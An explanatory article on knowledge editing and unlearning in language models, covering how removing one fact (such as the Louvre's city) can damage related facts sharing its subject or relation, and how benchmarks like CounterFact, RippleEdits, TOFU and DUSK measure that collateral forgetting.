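# Collateral forgetting of benign facts that share a subject or relation with removed facts

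## Facts in a language model and what it means to remove one

A large language model learns many facts from its training text, and developers sometimes want to remove some of them, such as a private address, an outdated claim, or a step in making a weapon. They can use two families of techniques. Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact in a trained model, usually by replacing it with a different answer. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, usually by further training. Both can also cause collateral forgetting, which is the loss of facts that should have stayed.

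Suppose someone wants to remove from a model the fact that the Louvre is in Paris, meaning only that the model should stop completing prompts about that fact correctly. After the removal, does the model still give 1793 as the year the Louvre opened? Does it still place the British Museum in London?

### The removed fact and its relatives

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Louvre, city, Paris). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) test for a triple by giving the model a prompt that contains the subject and relation, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and checking whether the object comes next. Triples also let researchers sort other facts by whether they share a subject or relation with a removed one.

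| Kind of fact | Example, if (Louvre, city, Paris) goes | Link to the removed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Same-subject fact | (Louvre, year of opening, 1793) | same entity, different relation |
| Same-relation fact | (British Museum, city, London) | same relation, different entity |
| Fact with the same relation and object | (Musée d'Orsay, city, Paris) | differs only in the entity |
| Entailed fact | (Louvre, country, France) | has to change, or loses its support, if the removed fact changes |

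The Musée d'Orsay also fits the British Museum's row, but it has its own because a crude removal could make "Paris" a less likely answer to any question about a city. That would damage the fact about the Musée d'Orsay but not the one about the British Museum.

The kinds also overlap in (Louvre, country, France), which has the same subject as the removed fact and depends on it. How it depends on that fact varies with the operation. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the country has to become Italy. If a deletion removes the city without replacing it, the model can no longer infer "France" from the city, but it may have learned the country separately.

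*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates damage to same-subject facts with the footballer Marco Reus. When an editing method changes his citizenship to Britain, the model's answers about his wife and his other relationships also turn into Britain-related words. The edit, which replaces a fact rather than removing one, was meant to change only his citizenship.

Removing a fact therefore raises two questions, which are how much other knowledge is lost with it and what the unit of removal should be. The second matters most for dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. For example, a model may know which animals carry a virus, which vaccine stops it, and how to make it spread more easily. Entity-level removal would take out everything the model knows about the virus. Fact-level removal would take out only the dangerous methods, but it is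 an option only if the other facts can survive.

### How a transformer completes the sentence

These language models are transformers. The way a transformer completes the prompt "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Paris" gives some idea of which facts share parts of the model.

The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the version of GPT-2 that most of this research uses. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones and never in the other direction. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one token at a time. Both parts add their output to the running vector, so for token $i$ at layer $\ell$:

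$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the vector of the final token, here "of", into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. "Paris" should come out on top.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out what happens in between by blocking parts of the computation and watching which blocks hurt. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, all of them prompts that the model completed correctly. They describe three steps:

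1. In the early layers, the MLPs load attributes of the subject onto the last token of its name, in this case the end of "Louvre".
2. Information about the relation ("is in the city of") reaches the final token.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the final token uses the relation to pull the matching attribute out of the subject's vector.

The evidence for the first step comes from translating the vector on the subject's last token into vocabulary words. In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Chromecast", GPT-J's list included "HDMI", "Google", "Android" and "wireless". When Geva and colleagues zeroed out early MLPs in GPT-2, the share of such words fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they zeroed out attention.

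For the other two steps, they stopped the final token from attending to selected parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the final token before the subject's attributes do. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention output at the final token already had the eventual answer as its top word. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it.

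Word order matters for collateral forgetting. "Louvre" comes before "is in the city of", and attention covers only the current and earlier words, so the model builds the vector on "Louvre" without information about which fact the prompt will require. It adds the city, the opening year and much else to that vector. Facts about the same subject therefore pass through one shared vector, while facts about different museums' cities share the later step that extracts the city.

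Meng and colleagues had reached a compatible picture by another method, causal tracing. They add noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restore one clean internal state at a time and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs' contribution peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at 1.6.

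### Stored content and the machinery that retrieves it

In the account above, a removal could change either the content that MLPs add to the subject's vector or the machinery that extracts an answer from that vector. An MLP is itself divided in a similar way. Its first matrix turns the incoming vector into a set of coefficients, and its second matrix holds value vectors. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. The value vectors are usually interpreted as holding the facts, and the coefficients as determining which facts are used.

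*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters which part of a model is changed. The study fine-tuned selected components of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly to replace facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Changes confined to the fact-lookup MLPs held up better when the question was asked in multiple-choice form, and the old answers were harder to restore by retraining. These changes also had fewer side effects than the alternatives. Methods that choose components by their effect on the output tended to select the ones that extract the fact from the subject's vector. Changing these leaves the old fact in the vector, where a differently worded prompt may still reach it, and alters parts that other facts also use.

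The division between content and the machinery that extracts it is not this clean. Geva and colleagues found that for 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, some attention head had the subject-to-answer mapping in its own weights, so attention heads hold some of the content. Liu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL the vector on the relation's last token also gathers content, encoding more words that suit the relation (city names, for a prompt about a city) until about layer 36 of 48. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations in attention more than in MLPs.

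*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the basic route, with later refinements, as the standard account. The most serious recent challenge concerns where facts are stored. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) took 2,000 facts from each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and searched for the smallest set of layers that the subject's tokens must pass through for the model to answer. The set averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding. For about four in five facts, a second, deeper set of layers was also enough. They call it simplistic to say that specific MLP layers store facts, and suggest that an edit works because it intervenes at a necessary stage, which may not be where the fact is stored. It is unclear whether models normally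 use the backup routes. If they do, removing a fact at one place could leave part of it intact and still damage whatever else depends on that place.

### Editing, unlearning, and deletion by editing

Editing and unlearning place different demands on the changed model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, write them side by side. Let $f_0$ be the original model, $f$ the changed one, $y$ the old answer to a question $x$ and $y^*$ the new one:

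- Editing: $f(x) = y^*$ if $x$ is within the scope of the edit, and $f(x) = f_0(x)$ otherwise.
- Unlearning: $f(x) \neq y$ if $x$ belongs to the forget set (the examples whose content should go), and $f(x) = f_0(x)$ otherwise.

The second line of demands is loose, since even gibberish satisfies $f(x) \neq y$. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a stricter standard, shared by many researchers, that counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set. That comparison is impractical for the Louvre fact, which appears throughout the training text. TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, uses invented facts so that experimenters can train a comparison model that never saw them.

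Both definitions also leave "otherwise" undefined. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) put rephrasings of the edited fact within an edit's scope and unrelated inputs outside it, then tested whether edits also change facts that follow from the edited one. One test reversed the relation, so that if an edit gives someone a new spouse, the new spouse's spouse has to change as well. Another required one further step of reasoning from the edited fact. On GPT-J, ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, passed 46% of the reversed questions and 51% of the one-step questions. Edits can therefore fail to change facts that they should change, in addition to altering facts that should stay the same, as the Reus edit did.

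There is also doubt about whether unlearning by fine-tuning removes the knowledge at all. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, unlearned ten well-known concepts in each of two 7-billion-parameter models, then restored the original components a few layers at a time. Restoring the MLPs' value vectors recovered almost nothing (below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), so the training had barely changed their content. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers brought recovery to 0.8 or more. The knowledge was still there, but the training had changed how the model retrieved it. Since other knowledge relies on the same retrieval, one would expect other answers to change too. As training suppressed the target further, answers to unrelated questions did drift further from the originals.

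Li and colleagues point out that an editing method can also delete facts if only its target is changed, for example from (Louvre, city, Rome) to (Louvre, city, unknown). ROME, which writes a new object into the weights of one MLP at an address computed from the subject's name, needs no other change. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) compared three targets: the bare word "dummy", an incorrect answer, and an evasive reply that acknowledges the topic without giving the information. Editing in an incorrect answer does not simply delete the fact, but replaces it with a falsehood that has its own entailments.

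Li and colleagues ran such deletions on real-world facts that Llama-2-7B had learned in pretraining, using refusals as the target, and compared them with ordinary unlearning. They measured word overlap with the correct answer, on which the unchanged model scored 0.82.

| Method | How it works | 40 removed facts (lower is better) | Facts to keep (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | unlearning: trains against the old answers | 0.00 | 0.00 |
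| Gradient difference | unlearning: the same, plus training on facts to keep | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| ROME | editing: rewrites one MLP | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| WISE | editing: keeps edits in a side memory | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | editing: restricts weight changes to protect other knowledge | 0.08 | 0.69 |

ROME and gradient ascent removed the facts by severely damaging the model. ROME's damage probably came more from the number of edits than from deletion itself. When Li and colleagues merged 80 questions into 16 longer ones with one refusal each, ROME performed almost as well as AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's results were also uneven. Its score for the facts to keep dropped to 0.25 on a set of invented contracts that the model had learned by fine-tuning.

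Hossain and Kagal found the same trade-off on TOFU. Using ROME with "dummy" as the new answer made the model statistically similar to one that had never seen the forgotten authors when tested on those authors. On the authors it should have kept, its word overlap with the right answers fell to 0.09, compared with 0.98 for the comparison model. In-context editing, which puts the new answers in the prompt, did less harm but doesn't change the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) accordingly classes editing as suppression of behaviour for the targeted facts.

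TOFU's forget set covers every fact about certain authors, and its retain set, the examples whose content should stay, covers other authors. The model doesn't have to keep any fact about a forgotten author, so even a perfect score would not show how removing only the fact about the Louvre's city affects the model's knowledge of its opening year.

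## Deciding which related facts should survive

Anyone who wants to remove one fact about the Louvre and keep the others has to decide which related facts should survive. The TOFU benchmark does not require this decision. Before changing the model, they need to list the facts that must go, the facts that must stay, and the facts that may change. A fair test leaves the third group out of the score because either outcome is acceptable.

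The lists matter because removing one fact sometimes requires removing related ones. A model made to forget that the Louvre is in Paris must also forget that the museum is in the 1st arrondissement of Paris, but if it forgets that the museum opened in 1793, that loss is collateral damage. Researchers have sorted such cases by three standards: logical dependence on the removed fact, support from other sources, and what a model retrained without the forget set would know. Each standard works for some requests and fails badly on others.

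### Logical dependence

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, spelled out the dependence standard for edits that replace or add facts. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests for "ripple effects", the changes that should follow from an edit. For each relation $r$, they listed by hand a set $D_r$ of relations that depend on it. The set for "mother", for instance, includes sibling, aunt and uncle. They also wrote a rule for working out the new object of each dependent relation.

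After an edit to one of an entity's relations, the model should give the same answers as before for the entity's relations outside $D_r$, at least among the 54 relations that the benchmark covers.

A single list for a whole relation does not fit every case. A footballer's new club may change his country of residence, but not if both clubs are in the same country. Cohen and colleagues' examples also conflict with each other. One rule derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother, while in another example, adding a sibling for the musician Prince should not change who his mother is. Both are reasonable. If the model has different mothers on record for two siblings, the rule implies that one record is wrong, but not which one. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

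Deletion weakens the standard further because it supplies no new fact that could make other answers false. For a deletion, dependent facts such as the Louvre's country therefore belong on the list of facts that may change. The opening year should clearly survive either operation under this standard, because it doesn't depend on the city.

### Support from other sources

Some unlearning requests name a document rather than a fact. A newspaper may want its report of an earthquake removed from a model, even though Wikipedia gives the same place and magnitude. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built an unlearning benchmark, DUSK, on the rule that a fact should stay if it also appears in the remaining documents. They created 120 fictitious professors and described them in five documents with different styles. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has twelve more of its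 own. They trained Llama-3-8B on all five, then tested nine methods for unlearning one document. For comparison, they trained another copy without that document.

This comparison model scored 5.2 out of 100 on professors found only in the removed document and 98.3 on the shared ones, measured by word overlap with the right answers. The nine unlearned models scored 24 to 55 on the first group, so they retained facts that should have been removed, and only 34 to 74 on the shared professors, whose facts should have stayed. Some loss was inevitable, since Jeung and colleagues ran every method until its score on professors found only in the other documents fell below 70. But under eight of the nine methods, scores fell by a larger proportion for the shared professors than for professors found only in the other documents, so appearing in the removed document made a fact more vulnerable even when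 four other documents supported it.

In DUSK, the facts about each professor are either all shared between documents or all unique to one document, so the benchmark, like TOFU, doesn't test whether a model can forget one fact about a person and keep another.

In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to the questions that auditors ask after unlearning. Their tool, LUCID, extracts triples from the forget and retain sets of MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books, and excludes from the audit every triple that occurs in both. This removed 31.7% of the facts in the news forget set and 33.7% in the books forget set. Leaving the duplicates in raised the models' measured overlap with the supposedly forgotten answers from 19.7% to 26.1%, so unlearning looked less effective than it was.

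LUCID counts two facts as the same only if subject, relation and object match exactly. Jiang and colleagues call this an approximation, because identical triples can mean different things in different contexts. Exact matching can also miss a duplicate that uses another name for the same entity.

The rule of keeping whatever the remaining texts support suits copyright claims, but it fails when the fact itself has to be removed. If the target is the fact that the Louvre is in Paris, the rule would keep it because many other texts state it. Likewise, if ten papers describe a dangerous laboratory method, removing one paper and keeping whatever the other nine support would not remove the method.

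### Retraining without the forget set

We could decide every case, including inferences that no hand-written rule anticipates, by retraining a model from scratch without the removed data and keeping whatever it knew. This would also keep us from mistaking some losses for collateral forgetting. In DUSK, the retrained model scored 84.8 on professors found only in the remaining documents, compared with 88.7 for the model trained on everything. An unlearning method that loses those roughly four points has done no worse than retraining.

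Retraining serves as a reference in proofs and in small experiments like this one, but developers can rarely use it for large models. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, describe it as often prohibitively expensive. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, point out that the original training data is often inaccessible.

Even with an unlimited budget for retraining, someone would still have to decide which text to leave out in the Louvre case. Dropping every document that places the Louvre in Paris would also drop much of the text that gives its opening year. If only the sentences that name the city were dropped, the new model could still infer it from passages about the Seine and the Métro. Which facts the retrained model learns depends on this choice, so someone has to decide first which neighbouring facts to keep.

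### Facts that give the removed one away

Suppose a model no longer gives the Louvre's city but still gives the museum's location as the right bank of the Seine. A reader can infer Paris from that location. The dependence standard protects the fact about the river because it doesn't follow from the city. Deep unlearning would not protect it, because under that standard a fact is gone only when nobody can infer it from the facts the model retains.

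Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured how far ordinary unlearning falls short of this. They chose 200 facts that each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, confidently affirmed. Starting from the subject of each fact, they took connected facts from a public knowledge graph (a network of triples), asked the model about them, and followed those it confidently affirmed for up to three steps. The facts they collected form the target's supporting subgraph. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how surely the target follows from the subgraph alone.

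If $G_e$ is the subgraph for target $e$ before unlearning, $G'_e$ the subgraph afterwards and $f$ the judge's rating, a method's score is the average over all targets of

$$\frac{f(G_e, e) - f(G'_e, e)}{f(G_e, e)}$$

A score of 1 means the judge could no longer infer any target, and 0 means no overall change. On 50 test cases, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

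In most settings, Wei and colleagues' score for the subgraph was at least 20% lower than their score for the target fact alone. One method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), lowers the probability of the old answers relative to the original model. In one run on Qwen, its score dropped from 0.39 for the target fact to 0.24 for the subgraph.

In one example, a model no longer confirmed with confidence that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still output that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target fact from these two facts, which make it likely but don't prove it, since an architect need not have designed every building a client owns. Blocking the inference would mean also removing either the building's owner or the firm's best-known association. That loss might be justified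 to protect a trade secret or a private address, but it would be pointless for an outdated claim.

Preserving neighbouring facts tends to conflict with blocking inference of the removed fact. Wei and colleagues report that when a model kept the same answers to at least 80% of questions about nearby facts, the supporting subgraph also remained largely intact. The pattern is clearer in Qwen than in Llama, where some runs changed few nearby answers but left few supporting facts. Part of the difference may come from the measurements, because a supporting fact counts as lost once the model's confidence in it drops, even if its answer stays the same.

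Widespread damage doesn't guarantee success either. In one Llama run, SCRUB, which trains a student model to depart from its teacher only on the forget set, scored 0.96 on the single facts, but its subgraph score was only 0.66. Only 24% of the supporting facts survived, and 85% of the answers about other nearby facts changed.

Wang and colleagues therefore choose which supporting facts to remove. Their method, from September 2026, has three stages:

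1. They search for chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object. They ask the model about each entity on the way, and also decode its intermediate layers for related entities that it doesn't mention in its answer.
2. They discard chains that don't support the target, using a language model as the judge, and chains containing a fact that the original model doesn't confidently know.
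3. They select the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain.

This last stage is a minimum cut, a standard problem in graph theory. If $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, the chosen set is

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

where $C$ ranges over the sets that interrupt every path from subject to object. For example, a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can rebuild it from knowing that Arthur is the father of both. Removing either fact about Arthur breaks the chain, so the method removes the one that the model holds less confidently.

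Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B with 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, choosing those with the most supporting paths. In the table, the first number in each cell is how far unlearning weakened the supporting paths, where 1 means it broke all of them. The second is the share of answers about nearby facts that did not change.

| Model and unlearning method | Target only | Target and whole subgraph | Target and minimum cut |
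|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO plus training on facts to keep | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.55 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Gemma, NPO plus training on facts to keep | 0.39 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.84 |

The minimum cut did best with NPO on Qwen, where it broke nearly as many paths as removing the whole subgraph and left far more nearby answers unchanged. With gradient ascent on Qwen, it hardly helped preserve nearby answers. On Gemma, it preserved them well but left many paths unbroken.

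The share of unchanged answers also overstates how well the method preserves nearby facts. Wang and colleagues exclude the supporting subgraph from those facts, so the facts they deliberately sacrifice never count as losses. Confidence is also a rough measure of a fact's value, since it gives little weight to a useful fact that is rarely mentioned.

The cut can only break paths that the search has found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid paths, while a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. On Qwen, the average score for weakening the paths fell as the number of targets grew, from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop partly to missed paths.

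### Checking the request against what the model knows

A list of facts to remove can include some that the model never learned. Kim and colleagues found that trying to remove these facts damages the model's other knowledge.

One experiment trained Llama-2-7B on ten facts about each of 20 target authors, all fictitious and taken from TOFU, along with everything about 180 other authors. One removal request covered five of the ten learned facts about each target. Another covered the same five plus five that the model had never seen. The experiment ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on each request and measured the probability that the model gave to the right answers.

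| Facts | Before | Learned facts requested | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned facts about the same authors, not in the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about the other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the never-learned facts barely improved the forgetting and did much more damage elsewhere. The gradients suggest why. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the model's loss on the forget set and $g_R$ the gradient on the facts to keep. For a small step of size $\eta$ that increases the loss on the forget set, the loss on the facts to keep changes by about

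$$\Delta L_R \approx \eta \, \langle g_F, g_R \rangle$$

A large positive inner product means the two sets push the weights in similar directions, so forgetting one harms the other. Because $g_F$ is an average over the request, Kim and colleagues could split it into a part from learned facts and a part from never-learned ones. The never-learned part had a much larger inner product with $g_R$ throughout unlearning. Their explanation is that the gradient for a learned fact mostly concerns that particular entity, while the gradient for a never-learned fact has no such target and so overlaps broadly with what the model needs for other answers.

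In the same table, same-subject facts left out of the request fell to 0.624, hardly further than facts about other authors. Kim and colleagues see this as a privacy failure, because a fact that a person forgets to list remains exposed. For fact-level removal, the result is encouraging, since sharing a subject with a removed fact brought little extra harm. However, the evidence is narrow because it comes from one method and one model, using invented facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning.

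Kim and colleagues try to build a better forget set without the training data by asking the model what it knows about an entity, turning its answers into triples, and probing for further details. They then ask each question several times and drop facts on which the model contradicts itself. On TOFU, 54% of the resulting facts were still outside the model's training set, compared with 91% for a simpler method that asks a language model to recall facts freely. The loss on facts to keep started at 0.45 and rose by 0.11 with their forget set and by 3.53 with the free-recall set.

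The list of facts to keep should also include only those the model could recall before the edit, because it can't forget any others. Cohen and colleagues scored only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

### Ten facts about the Louvre

Suppose the request is to delete (Louvre, city, Paris) without replacing Paris with another city. Which related facts should survive depends on whether the model only has to stop answering questions about the Louvre's city, or whether nobody should be able to work out the city from the model's other answers.

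| Fact | To stop direct answers | To prevent inference too |
|---|---|---|
| (Louvre, city, Paris) | remove | remove |
| (Louvre, district, 1st arrondissement of Paris) | remove | remove |
| (Louvre, country, France) | may change | may change |
| (Louvre, location, right bank of the Seine) | keep | remove |
| (Louvre, year of opening, 1793) | keep | keep |
| (Louvre, former use, royal palace) | keep | keep |
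| (Mona Lisa, museum, Louvre) | keep | keep |
| (Mona Lisa, city, Paris) | may change | remove |
| (Musée d'Orsay, city, Paris) | keep | keep |
| (British Museum, city, London) | keep | keep |

A fact with the same subject but a different relation would normally go on the list to keep. But the object of the arrondissement fact contains the word "Paris", so a model that gives the district has also given the city.

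Requiring the country, "France", to survive would penalise a model that had only inferred it from the city, while requiring it to disappear would penalise a model that had learned it from another source. The country can stay even under the stricter aim because France has many cities, although anyone guessing the city would try Paris first.

The fact that the Louvre is on the right bank of the Seine can stay if the aim is only to stop direct answers about which city the museum is in. If the aim is to prevent inference too, either this fact or the fact that the Seine flows through Paris has to be removed, because a model could combine them to work out the city. Removing the Louvre's position does less damage, since removing the fact about the Seine would also harm answers about the river that have nothing to do with museums.

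The museum's history as a royal palace is only a weak clue that it is in Paris, since French kings also had palaces elsewhere, such as Versailles. Wei and colleagues allow for such clues by counting a target as unlearned when the judge's rating is at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, this fact might have to be removed too, along with almost anything else that connects the museum with French history.

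The Mona Lisa's museum and city together reveal where the Louvre is, so preventing that inference means removing one of them. The city is the better choice because it follows from the fact being removed, whereas the museum is worth knowing for its own sake. If the aim is only to stop direct answers, the painting's city may change for the same reason the Louvre's country may.

The fact that the Musée d'Orsay is in Paris can't be used to infer the Louvre's city unless the graph links the two museums. If the model has also stored the fact that they face each other across the Seine, that fact should be removed and the Orsay's location kept.

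The model should answer questions about all ten facts before any of them goes into a forget set or a test. If it can't name the arrondissement, that fact should be left out of the forget set. If it can't give the opening year, a wrong answer after the removal doesn't count as damage.

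## Testing for damage to facts with the same subject or relation

After listing the facts to remove and keep, researchers test the changed model against both lists. Several benchmarks exist for this kind of test, most of them designed for edits that replace a fact rather than remove it. They differ in which neighbouring facts they cover and in what counts as keeping a fact, so the same method can look nearly harmless on one and destructive on another.

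### Other subjects with the same answer

Early tests for side effects used random, unrelated questions. Meng and colleagues found that such questions reveal little of the damage. They edited GPT-2 XL with MEND, a method that trains a second network to turn fine-tuning gradients into local weight changes. The model's accuracy on the random questions fell only from 24.2% to 24.1%.

They therefore built CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 edits that each replace a true object with a false one, and tested how each edit affected other facts with the same relation and true object. For an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris, they searched Wikidata, a public database of triples, for other entities in Paris, such as the Louvre, and sampled ten prompts about them. They expected the damage to be concentrated in these facts because the model represents their subjects by similar vectors.

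If $o^c$ is the original object (Paris) and $o^*$ the new one (Rome), the neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which

$$P(o^c) > P(o^*)$$

GPT-2 XL scored 78.1% before editing, 75.4% after edits with ROME and 37.9% after edits with MEND, so the random questions had missed a lot of damage. Yao and colleagues found an even wider gap on GPT-J with T-Patcher, which adds a neuron for each edit. T-Patcher left 96% of predictions unchanged on unrelated questions, but only 8% on CounterFact's neighbours.

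The neighbourhood score doesn't measure what a model knows about the edited subject, so a model could lose the Louvre's opening year, history and collection and still get a perfect score. All the neighbours also share the original object. In the Louvre example, where that object is Paris, CounterFact would cover the Musée d'Orsay but not the British Museum in London.

The score is also lenient because it compares only two objects. A model that now puts the Musée d'Orsay in Berlin still passes if it assigns Paris a higher probability than Rome. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the right object only 5 percentage points more probability than the false one on average. Many passes therefore reflect a small difference in probability rather than a fact the model could state.

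A high neighbourhood score also means little if the edit failed. The editing method Knowledge Neurons kept the score at 72.9%, but the new object was more probable than the old one in only 28.7% of cases after editing, compared with 22.2% before.

CounterFact includes one measure based on the edited subject. Meng and colleagues let the model write about the subject and compare its wording with Wikipedia articles about entities that really have the new property. If the edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the reference texts describe things in Rome. This measures how thoroughly the edit worked, and it might give a higher score to a model that replaces true statements about the Louvre with ones that fit Rome. Liu and colleagues, who reported the Marco Reus example, later supplemented CounterFact with questions about the edited subject's other relations.

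The neighbourhood prompts also work for testing a deletion, but the score does not, because it requires a new object for comparison and a deletion has none. The simplest substitute is to check whether the model still answers "Paris".

### The edited subject in the prompt

CounterFact tests the model on the Musée d'Orsay with a prompt that doesn't mention the Louvre. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that this omission hides a good deal of damage. They used ROME to edit a small version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then continued "Obama was born in", the model completed it with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely.

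The CounterFact+ benchmark puts a statement of the edit before every neighbourhood prompt. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is" then becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the correct answer is still French.

The table gives the neighbourhood score on both benchmarks. FT-L fine-tunes a single layer with a cap on how far each weight may move, and MEMIT extends ROME to several layers.

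| Method | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78% | 52% | 83% | 63% |
| FT-L | 71% | 38% | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, possibly because language models tend to repeat words they have just seen, so the damage from an edit is the gap between the edited and unedited model on the same prompts. For ROME on GPT-J, that gap is 4 points on CounterFact and 30 on CounterFact+. FT-L does worst or ties for worst on CounterFact but does best on CounterFact+, although it is less reliable than ROME and MEMIT at making an edit hold when the question is reworded.

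The difference may come from how a transformer recalls facts. ROME ties the new object, "Rome", to the vector at "Louvre". A prompt that mentions only the Musée d'Orsay never produces that vector, but if "Louvre" appears earlier in the text, attention can retrieve "Rome" from it when the model answers a question about the Musée d'Orsay. If so, the model still contains the fact about the Musée d'Orsay, but information from the edited subject overrides it. This failure is narrower than losing the fact, but it is common in practice because people often mention related museums together.

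Because the neighbourhood score covers only two words, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a measure over the whole vocabulary $W$. If $P$ is the unedited model's distribution for the next word and $P^*$ the edited model's, they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical:

$$\sum_{w \in W} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

On GPT-J, adding the sentence about the edit multiplied this divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but by only 1.6 for FT-L. The measure doesn't require a new object, so it also works for deletions. But it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, such as a shift from "Paris" to "central Paris".

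CounterFact+ has the same neighbours as CounterFact, so it still contains no questions about the Louvre's opening year.

### Other facts about the edited subject

RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues built on hand-written lists of dependent relations, covers the edited subject's other facts. It has six criteria, and the examples below all use the same edit, which gives the musician Prince a new sibling named Nicholas Carminowe.

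| Criterion | Example | After the edit, the answer should |
|---|---|---|
| Logical Generalization | Nicholas Carminowe's sibling | change to Prince |
| Compositionality I | the professions of Prince's siblings | include the new sibling's |
| Compositionality II | the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | include the new sibling |
| Subject Aliasing | the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | include the new sibling |
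| Preservation | Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling | stay |
| Relation Specificity | Prince's mother | stay |

Of the six RippleEdits criteria, only Preservation and Relation Specificity test retention. Preservation tests whether adding an object to a relation that can have several leaves the others in place. Relation Specificity tests whether other facts about the same subject are retained. No criterion tests retention of facts that share the relation but have a different subject, because Cohen and colleagues meant RippleEdits to complement benchmarks like CounterFact.

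They drew the edits from Wikidata in three groups: 2,000 facts that had recently been added or changed, 1,000 facts about randomly chosen entities, and 1,000 about entities with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. The recent facts are real updates, but for the other two groups they replaced the true object with a false one of the same type, such as London for Paris as the capital of France. They then took other triples about each subject from Wikidata, sorted them by criterion, and turned them into questions with a template for each relation. Each edit has on average about 4 to 8 questions on Relation Specificity, depending on the group, but only about half a question on Preservation. This may be why Preservation scores vary so widely. For MEMIT on GPT-2, the score was 20% for random entities and 100% for popular ones.

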